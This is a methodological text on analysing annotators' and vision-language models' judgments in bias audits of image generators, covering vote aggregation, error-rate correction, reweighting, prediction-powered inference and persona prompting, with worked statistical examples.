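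## Analysing the answers and correcting the audit's figures

The auditor has several judgments of each picture and must combine them into one figure, such as "20% of these people look unclean". Many auditors take a majority vote, which discards the coders' disagreement. Other methods keep it, and some can also estimate how far the coders' errors have shifted the figure.

### Majority voting and the pictures it drops

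In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) audited DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion with prompts for occupations, personality traits and simply "person". They took 50 pictures of people for each prompt. Three Mechanical Turk workers recorded the gender, age and race of the people in each picture, choosing among seven racial groups. If at least two workers agreed, the researchers treated their answer as the ground-truth label. If all three differed, the researchers marked the label "unclear" and excluded the picture.

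The rule is easy to apply and protects against one careless worker. But when three people give three different answers about a figure's race, the figure is probably ambiguous, so the excluded pictures are not a random selection.

Suppose everyone sees the person in 60 of 100 pictures as White. The other 40 pictures are ambiguous, and 50% of viewers would label each one White, 30% Latino and 20% Middle Eastern. Three random viewers will give three different answers 18% of the time (6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2), so about seven of the 40 pictures will have no majority and drop out. The majority vote also favors the most common answer in the remaining pictures.

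| | All viewers' answers | Majority of three, unclear pictures dropped | Most common answer among thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | 86.2% | 100% |
| Latino | 12% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Middle Eastern | 8% | 4.5% | 0% |

Adding respondents makes this worse, because with a large panel "White" wins the vote for every figure. Naik and Nushi found no Middle Eastern figures from either generator for the prompt "person", and no Latino figures from Stable Diffusion. The generators may have drawn none, but the result would look the same if one worker in three had regularly labelled figures as Middle Eastern or Latino and been outvoted.

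Exclusions can also create a difference between prompts. If two prompts each produce 50 pictures, 30 of them labeled White, but the auditor excludes 2 unclear pictures from the first set and 15 from the second, the White shares are 63% and 86%. Naik and Nushi dropped some prompts, such as those that produced photographers with cameras in front of their faces. That is reasonable for coding race, but the auditor should publish the number of unclear pictures for each remaining prompt. The simplest correction is to count all the votes instead of only the winning label for each picture, as in the first column of the table.

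### One true label per picture

A majority vote also gives a careful worker and a careless one the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a model that weights them differently. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to estimate patients' "true response" from recorded answers. In their model each worker has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that worker gives each answer for each true label. If $\pi_c$ is the share of pictures whose true label is $c$, and $h_m(k\mid c)$ is the probability that worker $m$ answers $k$ when the truth is $c$, then

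$$\Pr(\text{truth}=c\mid\text{answers})\;\propto\;\pi_c\prod_m h_m(k_m\mid c).$$

Suppose half of all figures are unclean. One worker is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The more accurate worker answers "unclean" and the other two answer "clean". The score for "unclean" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and the score for "clean" is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that the figure is unclean is therefore 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 80%, even though two of the three workers answered "clean".

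Nobody knows the workers' error rates in advance, so software estimates them along with the labels. It can start from the majority answers, work out how often each worker disagrees with them, use those rates to recalculate the labels, and repeat until the results stop changing.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out the model's assumptions: each picture has one true label, each worker behaves consistently, and workers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. These assumptions are plausible for mud on a sleeve. But if some respondents come from a community where ripped jeans are normal, the model would treat their answers about the jeans as errors and give those respondents less weight on every other picture, including those with mud. It would also treat the majority's agreement as accuracy, even if that agreement came from a shared interpretive bias.

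Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, changed the model so that each item has one true label per subpopulation. They tested it on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five answers per item. As the two groups disagreed about more items, majority voting and the Dawid-Skene model became less accurate about the minority's view, while NUTMEG still recovered most of it. The simulation favored NUTMEG because it gave every group a single true opinion on each item, as NUTMEG assumes. With real annotators, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted judgments of politeness better but showed no significant gain for offensiveness. The researchers suspect that people within each group differed too much about what is offensive.

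When the minority made up 30% of the simulated annotators, five answers per item were enough to estimate its view with 92% accuracy. At 10%, the same accuracy would have required more than 15. Five answers at 30% and 15 at 10% both average 1.5 minority answers per item, so accuracy depends more on the number of minority answers than on the total. An auditor should therefore fix the number of answers from each population in advance.

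### Separating pictures, people and populations

For ratings on a scale, a mixed-effects model can show where the disagreement comes from without assuming any true label. When respondent $j$ from population $p$ rates image $i$, the rating is

$$y_{ijp}=\mu+I_i+P_p+R_j+(IP)_{ip}+e_{ijp},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and each of the other terms has its own variance.

| Term | What a large variance means |
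|---|---|
| Image, $I_i$ | The pictures differ in ways that viewers generally agree on |
| Population, $P_p$ | Some populations rate every picture higher or lower, perhaps because of standards or translation |
| Respondent, $R_j$ | Some people are stricter than others in their own population |
| Image by population, $(IP)_{ip}$ | Populations disagree about particular pictures, beyond any general strictness |
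| Noise, $e_{ijp}$ | Individuals react differently to particular pictures, or answer inconsistently |

The image-by-population variance is the term that indicates a cultural difference in what people see. If one population rates every picture half a point lower, the difference goes into the population term, but if two populations agree about mud and differ by a point about ripped jeans, it goes into the image-by-population term. A population's habit of avoiding the ends of the scale also adds to the image-by-population term, so the auditor should check whether the populations rank the pictures differently.

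*Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* (Hester, Xie and Hehman, 2021) fitted a more detailed model of this kind to 2.6 million ratings by 11,481 people in 45 countries. Each person rated 120 photographed faces on one of 13 traits, such as "trustworthy" or "aggressive". They rated every face twice, so the model could separate a person's stable reaction to a face from inconsistency in their ratings.

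On average, differences between individual raters accounted for 29.1% of the variance, individual reactions to particular faces for 15.6%, and the faces themselves for 10.0%. Country and region accounted for 2.1%, and their combinations with particular faces for 1.1%. A second dataset, from 41 countries, showed the same pattern. The raters in the first dataset were mostly young (average age 22.6) and judged character and looks. Nobody has published such a breakdown for ethnicity or cleanliness in generated pictures.

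The image-by-population term can matter to an audit even when it makes up a small share of the variation in ratings. Suppose two populations agree on 90 of 100 pictures and differ by a full point on the other ten. If the standard deviation is 0.65 points for the pictures' average scores and 1 point for ratings of the same picture, the term makes up only about 1.6% of the variation. The auditor should therefore report both the variance and a list of the pictures with the largest estimated differences.

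Leaving out the respondent and image terms can produce false findings. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) compared ratings in three countries. In the raw analysis, the countries seemed to respond differently to the four prompts, but this effect was no longer significant (p = 0.43) once the researchers allowed for differences between listeners and between songs. The countries still differed in a more detailed way, over which descriptions fitted which prompts.

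An audit with two or three populations also has too few to estimate the variance between populations. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, mention a rule of thumb of at least six groups. With fewer, the auditor can estimate each population's average directly and leave the other terms unchanged. All populations must judge the same pictures. Saakyan and colleagues reanalyzed eight collections of safety ratings but had to exclude CulturalFrames from their item-by-item comparison because each country had rated its own pictures.

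For that comparison, they calculated the probability that most people in a group would find an item unsafe. They first assumed that every possible share of people objecting was equally likely. If $k$ of $n$ respondents object, the share in the whole group then follows a Beta$(1+k,\,1+n-k)$ distribution, and the probability of a majority is the probability that this share is above 0.5. It is 98% when five out of five respondents object and 94% when three out of three do. The researchers called an item culturally sensitive if it was more likely than not that exactly one group would find it unsafe. In most of the collections, roughly 10% of items met this definition.

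Chance probably explains some of these flags. If two groups of five respondents were drawn from the same population, and that population was evenly split about a picture, the rule would flag the picture as culturally sensitive about 30% of the time. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the required probability from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of sensitive items fell to about 3%. An auditor who uses this method should shuffle the respondents between populations, count again, and report how many flags appear by chance.

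### Reweighting to a target population

If some groups are overrepresented among the respondents, the auditor can give their answers less weight. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) recommends identifying the characteristics that affect both who takes part and how they answer, collecting data on them from the annotators and from a census or good survey, and calculating weights that make the annotators match the population on those characteristics. In the simplest case, a group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

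Suppose 160 of 200 respondents are under 35, but 40% of the target population is. Of the younger respondents, 20% call the man in ripped jeans unclean, compared with 45% of the older ones. Without weighting, 25% of all respondents call him unclean. The younger respondents get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the older ones 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted result is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 45% = 35%.

This makes the estimate less precise. The effective sample size is

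$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}=\frac{200^2}{160\times0.5^2+40\times3^2}=100,$$

so the weighted survey is about as precise as one with 100 respondents in the right proportions.

Weighting also assumes that the older people who answered resemble those who didn't. If the 40 older respondents are all city dwellers who spend hours online, tripling their weight won't reveal what older farmers think. Weighting can't make up for a group with no respondents, and it can't remove a stereotype that every group shares.

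### Correcting a share for coding errors

Most auditors can't afford to survey people about every picture, so they base their figures on the codes of a small team. They can correct those figures if they can measure how often the coders disagree with a chosen reference population. Suppose the reference population is Nigerian adults, and a picture counts as unclean if most of them would call it unclean. The coders' sensitivity is the share of the unclean pictures that they mark as unclean. Their specificity is the share of the remaining pictures that they leave unmarked.

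Take 100 pictures of which 20 are unclean by this standard, and coders with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. They mark 18 of the 20 unclean figures, but also 16 of the 80 others. The audit reports 34%, and almost half of the marked figures are mistakes. In general, if $\theta$ is the share by the reference standard, $p$ the observed share, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, then

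$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Subtracting $1-q_0$ from both sides leaves $\theta$ times $q_0+q_1-1$ on the right, and dividing by that factor gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}=\frac{0.34+0.8-1}{0.8+0.9-1}=\frac{0.14}{0.7}=0.20.$$

The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Whether the raw estimate is too high or too low depends on the true share, $\theta$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI systems that grade other systems' answers, and shows that the raw estimate is too high whenever $\theta$ is below $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$. For these coders that point is two-thirds, so they overstate how common a trait is when fewer than two-thirds of the figures have it.

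*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) tested the correction on generated faces that Mechanical Turk workers had labeled by hand. The workers labeled 64.2% of the faces from the generator StyleGAN2 as women. Software that classified 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men correctly gave a share of 61.0%, which the correction raised to 63.8%. For Stable Diffusion and the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", the software gave 20.3%, which the correction lowered to 18.7%, compared with 18.6% from the hand labels. Teo and colleagues point out that some published improvements in fairness were smaller than the errors they found in uncorrected figures.

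The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures in the audit, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of unclean and other pictures used to measure the error rates. With 200 pictures in the audit, and error rates measured on 20 unclean pictures and 80 others, the 95% margin is about 14 percentage points. The audit can then say only that the share is between 6% and 34%. The raw 34% would have had a margin of under 7 points, but around the wrong number. Most of the uncertainty about the error rates comes from the specificity, so any extra survey money should go to pictures that the reference population finds clean.

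The correction can also give impossible results. With a specificity of 0.8, an observed share of 15% is corrected to −7%. A small negative figure can be due to chance, but a large one means that the error rates do not apply to these pictures.

The formula also requires one correct label per picture. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree on the label or have some rule for settling disagreements. Going by the majority of Nigerian adults is one such rule, but it gives the same label to a picture that 55% find unclean as to one that 95% find unclean. Each reference picture needs enough respondents to establish the majority, or the survey's random error will look like coding error.

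### When the coders' errors differ between groups

Bias audits usually compare groups of depicted people, and coders' errors can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose a generator draws each of two groups as unclean 20% of the time. The coders have a sensitivity of 0.9 for both groups, but their specificity is 0.9 for the first and 0.8 for the second, perhaps because they mistake the second group's work clothes for dirty ones.

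| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share by the reference standard | 20% | 20% |
| Unclean figures that coders mark | 0.9 × 20% = 18% | 0.9 × 20% = 18% |
| Other figures that coders mark | 0.1 × 80% = 8% | 0.2 × 80% = 16% |
| Observed share | 26% | 34% |

The coders alone created a gap of eight percentage points. They can even reverse a real difference. If the first group's true share were 25%, its observed share would be 30%, and the audit would still report that the generator draws the second group as dirtier.

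Correcting both groups with the same error rates widens the false gap between them. With the average specificity of 0.85, the corrected shares are 14.7% and 25.3%, a gap of almost 11 points, up from 8. The gap widens because the correction divides every difference by $q_0+q_1-1$, here 0.75, whether or not the difference is real.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from real data, in which an AI model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points because the grader was barely better than chance at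 judging one model's answers.

So the auditor has to measure the error rates separately for each depicted group, which takes many pictures. With 80 clean pictures per group, estimated specificities of 0.9 and 0.8 differ by 10 points with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the auditor couldn't be sure they differ. With 250 per group, the margin is about 6 points. Fiedler warns that an interval that includes zero doesn't prove the error rates are equal. The same applies to comparisons between prompts, for example when one prompt produces older figures and the coders are stricter about old faces.

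An auditor who can't do any of this can still report how large the coders' bias would have to be to explain the result. If the sensitivity and the true share $\theta$ are the same for both groups, a difference in specificity of $\Delta q_0$ creates a gap of $(1-\theta)\Delta q_0$. At a true share of 20%, a difference in specificity of 10 points would create a gap of 8 points, and a difference of that size is easy to imagine for a trait like cleanliness. A gap of 40 points would need a difference of 50 points, which is hard to imagine.

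### A few careful judgments and many cheap ones

Newer methods combine a small number of careful judgments with many cheap ones. In an audit, the careful judgments could come from a survey of the reference population and the cheap ones from the coders. The best known is prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023. Its estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\bar Z+\lambda\,(\hat p-\hat p_{\text{survey}}),$$

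where $\bar Z$ is the survey's result for a random sample of the audit's pictures, $\hat p_{\text{survey}}$ is the coders' share for the same pictures, $\hat p$ is their share for the rest, and $\lambda$ sets how much the coders' answers count. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the cheap judgments are biased. The coders' bias affects both of their shares equally and cancels out.

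Suppose the survey finds that 21% of 100 randomly chosen pictures are unclean. The coders mark 35% of those 100 pictures as unclean, and 34% of the other 900. With $\lambda=1$ the estimate is 21 + (34 − 35) = 20%, and with $\lambda=0.5$ it is 20.5%. For coders with the error rates above, a $\lambda$ close to 0.5 gives the most precise estimate, while $\lambda=1$ is barely more precise than the survey alone.

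The gain depends on how closely the cheap labels follow the careful ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) estimates, as a rule of thumb, that the number of careful labels needed falls by a fraction of about $R^2$, the squared correlation between cheap and careful labels. For these coders $R^2$ is about 0.35, so about 65 surveyed pictures combined with the coders' labels would give the same precision as 100 surveyed pictures alone. With 100 surveyed pictures, adding the coders' labels cuts the margin of error from about 8 percentage points to 6.5. Such modest gains seem to be common. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that improvements are often small or negligible in practice, and that the quality of cheap labels is rarely uniform.

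Even alone, the survey of 100 pictures is more precise than the error-rate correction, with a margin of 8 points rather than 14. The correction is still useful when the surveyed pictures are not a random sample of the audit, for example if they come from an earlier study with more unclean figures. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates can then be biased, while the correction stays valid as long as the error rates carry over. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to a kind of comparison missing from its calibration data, calls that assumption plausible but untested.

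Auditors can also choose which pictures to survey. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, collect careful labels more often where the cheap labels are most uncertain. An auditor could survey half of the pictures that the coders disagreed on and a tenth of the others. The auditor would then need to weight each surveyed picture by 2 if the coders disagreed on it and by 10 if they agreed, or the disputed pictures would count too much.

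Small audits also have the problem of few pictures per prompt. Kwon and colleagues had only 16 per adjective for each type of prompt, too few to correct each adjective separately. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) found that correcting within a single small task did not work well and that borrowing information from other tasks was crucial. For the ugliness audit, this would mean estimating the coders' errors partly from all 13 adjectives together. Doing so carries the risk Fiedler describes, because the coders may make different errors about "decaying" people than about "arrogant" ones.

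### Reporting results by population

All these corrections depend on the reference population. Suppose the coders have a sensitivity of 0.9 against two populations, but a specificity of 0.8 against the first and 0.9 against the second. The coders' 34% then corresponds to 20% for the first population and (0.34 − 0.1)/0.8 = 30% for the second. Both figures are correct, and the auditor should publish both.

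For a comparison between prompts, the auditor should calculate the difference separately in each population and check whether it keeps its sign. Here is a hypothetical result for three populations that judged the same pictures:

| Population | Unclean, neutral prompt | Unclean, ugliness prompt | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 32% | +12 | +5 to +19 |
| B | 35% | 44% | +9 | +2 to +16 |
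| C | 15% | 18% | +3 | −4 to +10 |

Population B sees far more unclean figures than A under both prompts, but the difference between the prompts is similar in the two populations. The difference is positive in every population, though the interval for C includes zero. The auditor can write that viewers in A and B see more unclean figures when the prompt mentions ugliness, and that the result for C is uncertain. It would be wrong to write that viewers in C don't see the effect. It would also be wrong to write that C differs from B, because the gap between them is 6 points, with a margin of about 10 if the two estimates are independent.

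Matching signs are weak evidence without confidence intervals. If the prompts made no difference, three independent estimates would have the same sign a quarter of the time. Estimates from the same pictures will agree more often than that, because an unusually dirty batch of pictures shifts them all in the same direction. The auditor can get valid intervals by bootstrapping the differences, resampling both the pictures and the respondents.

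If the result changes sign between populations, an overall average can hide it. For example, +10 points in one population and −8 in another of equal size average to +1, which looks like no effect. In that case, the auditor should report the two results separately and look at the pictures the populations disagreed about most. If those pictures show ripped jeans, the auditor can report separate results for dirt and for damaged clothes.

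## Using AI models as coders

Many audits from 2025 and 2026 use a vision-language model, a program that answers written questions about a picture in text, to do the coding. This is far cheaper than paying people, but the auditor still has to check the model's codes against someone's judgment. Published checks vary widely in whose judgment was used and how independent it was.

### From codebook to codes

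The auditor sends the model a picture, the codebook's definitions and the permitted answers, and asks for the codes in a fixed format, usually JSON. For the hygiene codebook, the model might return `{"dirt_on_skin": "no", "damaged_clothing": "yes", "litter": "cannot be seen"}`, which a program can add directly to a spreadsheet. The request should leave out the prompt that produced the picture, for the same reason that human coders shouldn't see it.

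*Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to answer a rubric of yes/no questions, such as whether the pictures reinforce a negative stereotype about clothing. GPT-4o answered each question with a 1 or a 0 and gave its reasons. The paper called the share of 1s a "Social Stereotype Index".

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, used GPT-4o to code plainer facts about objects. Their audit, SODA, covered pictures generated from prompts such as "car for women". GPT-4o first looked at 20 sample pictures for each combination of object and image generator and proposed four attributes to record, such as a car's body type. It then coded these and four standard attributes, such as color, in all 8,000 pictures. That makes 64,000 codes, which would take a person more than four working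 weeks at ten seconds each.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) coded the apparent gender and race of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images used to train other models. At ten seconds per person, this would take one full-time coder almost 280 years. For race, three vision-language models labeled a sample, and the researchers kept only the people on whom all three agreed. They then trained a classifier on those labels and ran it on everyone.

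### Whose judgment served as the standard

A fourth study, Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used GPT-4o to help test a method for making generated people more varied. The four studies checked their AI coders against different people:

| Study (all 2025) | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barve and colleagues | Two authors, who reviewed GPT-4o's answers on 90 sets of four pictures | 88.39% mean accuracy |
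| Choi and colleagues | One author, who checked 1,040 codes | 92.3% agreement |
| Kupssinskü and colleagues | Two annotators, who each coded 1,200 pictures | 24% to 100% agreement, depending on the trait, the pictures and the annotator |
| Girrbach and colleagues | Two annotators, who coded 648 pictures | Average kappa of 0.638 for race |

The standard in the first study was not very independent of GPT-4o. The two authors judged answers that GPT-4o had already given, and they could see its reasons. People are probably more likely to accept an answer they are reviewing than to reach the same answer on their own. The team had also used GPT-4o to help identify stereotypes when drafting the rubric.

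Like raw agreement, accuracy can look high simply because most answers are "no". After Barve and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to reduce stereotypes, its index for occupations fell to 0.11. If the authors would also have found stereotypes in 11% of cases, a program that always answered "no" would have been 89% accurate, about the same as GPT-4o's 88.77% on these pictures.

For prompts with adjectives, such as "rude", GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79% before the rewriting to 93% after it, and the index fell from 0.37 to 0.18. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether GPT-4o coded too many stereotypes or too few. In the extreme case, where all the earlier errors were stereotypes that GPT-4o coded and the authors did not, the index based on the authors' own coding would have started at about 0.16, leaving little to reduce. An auditor therefore needs the rate of each type of error, both before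 and after the rewriting.

Choi and colleagues used one author who had not worked on the design or the coding. This is better, but agreement between people can't be measured with only one human coder. Most of the 80 disagreements concerned borderline categories or what an attribute covered. The color of a toaster is also much easier to code than a person's ethnicity, so the 92.3% agreement is weak evidence about audits of people.

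The test by Kupssinskü and colleagues is the most informative because they report results for each trait separately. Their annotators saw the pictures in random order and did not know which came from the debiased generator.

| Pictures and trait | GPT-4o and annotator 1 | GPT-4o and annotator 2 | The two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' gender, original | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Nurses' gender, debiased | 96% | 90% | 92% |
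| Firefighters' race, original | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Firefighters' race, debiased | 63% | 59% | 74% |
| CEOs' age, original | 24% | 67% | 50% |
| CEOs' age, debiased | 80% | 95% | 83% |

Agreement on race was high for the original pictures of firefighters mainly because almost all of the firefighters looked White. In the debiased pictures, where the figures were more varied, GPT-4o agreed with each annotator less often than the annotators agreed with each other. An auditor who had validated GPT-4o only on the original pictures would have trusted it too much on the debiased ones.

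For the original CEOs, GPT-4o's "accuracy" is 24% or 67%, depending on which annotator is the standard. The annotators agreed on half of the pictures. A coder can match both annotators on that half but at most one on the other half, so the highest possible average agreement is 50% + ½ × 50% = 75%. GPT-4o averaged about 46%. A newer model could do much better, but it couldn't exceed 75% unless the annotators first agreed on what "elderly" means.

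The abstract says that GPT-4o's evaluation did not differ significantly from a human one. In the detailed results, however, GPT-4o differed significantly from the annotator in five of the twelve comparisons. The lack of a significant difference in the other seven doesn't prove that GPT-4o and the annotators are equivalent.

In the LAION-400M study, the classifier agreed with the annotators about race almost as much as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.638 compared with 0.654). It also confused similar groups, such as White, Latino and Middle Eastern people, or East and Southeast Asians. This is good evidence that the classifier could replace one of these two annotators, but two people can't represent a population. The researchers had also chosen the 648 pictures to balance the classifier's labels, which they say raised the agreement between the humans.

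The classifier scored 87.4% on a separate test of race, but the three vision-language models labeled that test, so the score only measures agreement between programs. Training on unanimous labels also leaves out most ambiguous faces.

Training can make a model agree much more closely with a particular standard. *BiasIG* (2026) compared five models' labels for 1,000 generated pictures with those of ten annotators, and the models' accuracy on race ranged from 71% to 89%. Training one of them on 195,028 photographs from FairFace raised its accuracy from 74.3% to 98.6%. The model had learned to apply the categories much as the annotators did. It might do worse against people who define the categories differently, since Khan and Fu found that face datasets use conflicting rules for the same racial labels.

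Alvero and colleagues (2026) decided in advance that their main automated attractiveness score had to correlate at 0.50 or more with the ratings by American adults. The correlation was 0.48, so they based their claims about human perception on the human ratings.

### Consistent answers and shared bias

A model doesn't get tired, and an auditor can set it to give its most likely answer every time. Even then, its answers can vary between runs. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, ran the small model Qwen2-VL-7B twice with this setting, and 12% to 21% of its ratings changed, probably because of rounding in the computation.

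Averaging repeated runs of one model reduces random error but not the model's interpretive bias, because running one model sixteen times is more like asking one person sixteen times than asking sixteen people.

Some evidence suggests that models take a European or North American view by default. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, showed 3,000 street scenes to three models, first with a neutral prompt and then with prompts for seven world regions. The neutral descriptions were closest to those written from a European or North American perspective. When the models scored the streets, the scores under the sub-Saharan Africa prompt differed most from the neutral scores, by 0.35 to 0.51 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for Europe and North America. Scores for wealth changed the most, so the choice of perspective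 may be a particular problem for audits that code signs of poverty.

This part of the study compares the models only with themselves. It shows that their default is close to their own version of a Western view, but real Europeans might see the streets differently.

The coder may also share errors with the generator it is auditing. Suppose both have learned from web captions to associate headscarves with Middle Eastern women. The generator puts a headscarf on every "Lebanese woman", and the coder labels every woman in a headscarf Middle Eastern. The audit would then record the images as matching the prompt and miss the stereotype.

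Girrbach and colleagues found evidence that models that read images and models that generate them learn similar associations. They measured how often words such as "sailor" appeared with pictures of women or men in the dataset LAION-400M. These counts predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in gender associations in a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and about 64% in two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The models were trained on LAION-400M or a similar dataset. The results make shared errors plausible, but they don't show that CLIP would miscode Stable Diffusion's pictures.

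A model used as a coder may favor pictures from related models. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, analyzed 1.29 million scores for image captions by 12 models. Models tended to favor their own captions, and some favored captions from related models. Combining scores from several models reduced the bias. Captions are text, so this is only indirect evidence about coding pictures. A similar bias could affect two of the audits above, in which GPT-4o coded pictures from other OpenAI models, DALL-E 3 in one and GPT Image-1 in the other.

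Choi and colleagues repeated their coding with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and the bias scores correlated at more than 0.85. This agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of GPT-4o produced the main results, but it can't rule out an error that all three models learned from similar web data.

### Models that answer as someone else

An auditor could try to replace the survey by giving a model a persona, a short description of the person it should answer as. The prompt could be "You are a 40-year-old woman in Lagos. How clean does this man look?" Researchers got discouraging results in 2026 when they tested personas on several kinds of image judgment, though they did not test judgments of ethnicity or cleanliness.

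The most recent models tested were Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude-Opus-5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, gave them personas based on about 90 real people who had judged subtitled film clips. Some of these viewers were deaf or hard of hearing, and the rest were hearing people who spoke English, Polish or Spanish. Their answers showed seven clear differences between groups that a model could fairly be expected to reproduce, but the personas reproduced none of them. For example, all 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two lines of subtitles to three, compared with 14 of the 27 English speakers, whereas every persona preferred two lines.

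The personas also varied much less than people did. When people chose where to break a line, some picked the version that kept phrases together 23% of the time and others always did. The spread among the personas was 8 to 20 times smaller for two of the models and zero for Claude. An auditor could mistake this agreement for public opinion, as with AI-written answers in a human survey.

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad came closer to the comparison an audit needs. They wrote personas from the profiles of real people who had rated photographs and paintings, then checked whether the gaps between groups of personas matched the gaps between the real groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, the gaps between nationalities scored 0.121 against the people whose profiles they had used, but only 0.021 against other raters of the same pictures. The personas therefore reflected almost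 nothing general about nationality.

People with a strong interest in art gave paintings higher ratings, and the personas reproduced this fairly well, scoring 0.229. But the score fell to 0.032 once the researchers removed the average gap between the groups. The personas had reproduced art lovers' higher ratings overall, but hardly any of the differences in how the groups rated particular paintings. An audit of ripped jeans depends on these image-specific differences, which are the image-by-population term in a mixed-effects model.

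In one set of photographs, the personas' ratings reversed the real gaps between beginners and experienced photographers. Yet a simple classifier could often tell from a persona's written comments how experienced the persona was supposed to be. A comment that sounds right for a group is therefore poor evidence that the rating is right. These results come from a small 2024 model, so the exact scores may not apply to newer ones, but Chen's tests of much stronger models support the same conclusion.

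Agreement between models doesn't solve the problem either. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that telling models to answer as older or younger people greatly changed their ratings of the emotions in pictures. The changes were similar across models, but they occurred on the wrong pictures.

Personas seem to affect how a model judges a picture more than how it describes it. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* (da Silva, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 60,000 answers about city scenes from each of two small models, using 24 personas. The descriptions barely changed across personas, but the reasons the models gave for liking or disliking a scene changed much more, especially between rich and poor personas. An auditor could easily mistake this difference in reasons for a difference in what rich and poor people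 see.

Naming a region in the prompt has a similarly limited effect. Zhao and colleagues compared models' descriptions of places in Britain with descriptions that people had written for a public photo archive. Asking for a British perspective reduced the distance between the models' descriptions and the human ones by only 1% to 3%. The human descriptions were also far more varied than the models'.

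Models do better when they estimate a group's answers instead of answering as one of its members. Chen tested this with visual illusions, such as two equal lines that look unequal. When the three recent models answered for themselves, they showed 1% to 20% of the effect that the illusions have on people. When they estimated what percentage of adults would choose each answer, they showed 65% to 85% of that effect.

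An auditor could therefore ask a model, "What percentage of adults in Lagos would call this man unclean?" The answer would be a single number with no reliable margin of error. In Chen's tests, two of the models predicted almost no effect for one illusion that strongly misleads people, and two overestimated the effect of a weak one by a factor of four or five. Chen could identify these errors only because 256 people had already judged the same kinds of illusion.

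## Choosing and combining the methods

An auditor has to divide a limited budget between coders and a survey. Coders are better at finding and explaining details, while a survey can test whether other people see what the coders saw.

| | Multiple-coder review | Crowd survey |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Moderate, with only a few judgments per picture | Low, with enough respondents |
| Shared bias | Remains if the coders have similar assumptions | Shrinks only if the sample includes people without the bias |
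| Depth of interpretation | High, because coders can discuss a picture and give reasons | Low, usually a click and sometimes a short comment |
| Rare or subtle cues | Coders can learn what to look for and zoom in | Respondents may miss the cue, and a few careless ones can inflate a rare trait |
| Cost | Low for a few hundred pictures | Cents per rating, plus recruitment and translation |
| Speed | Slow, because of training and discussion | Fast, once the survey is ready |
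| Transparency | Hard to document, because coders may use unwritten rules | Easy to document, because everyone gets the same written instructions |
| Harm to participants | A few people see many demeaning pictures | Many people see a few each, including members of the groups depicted |

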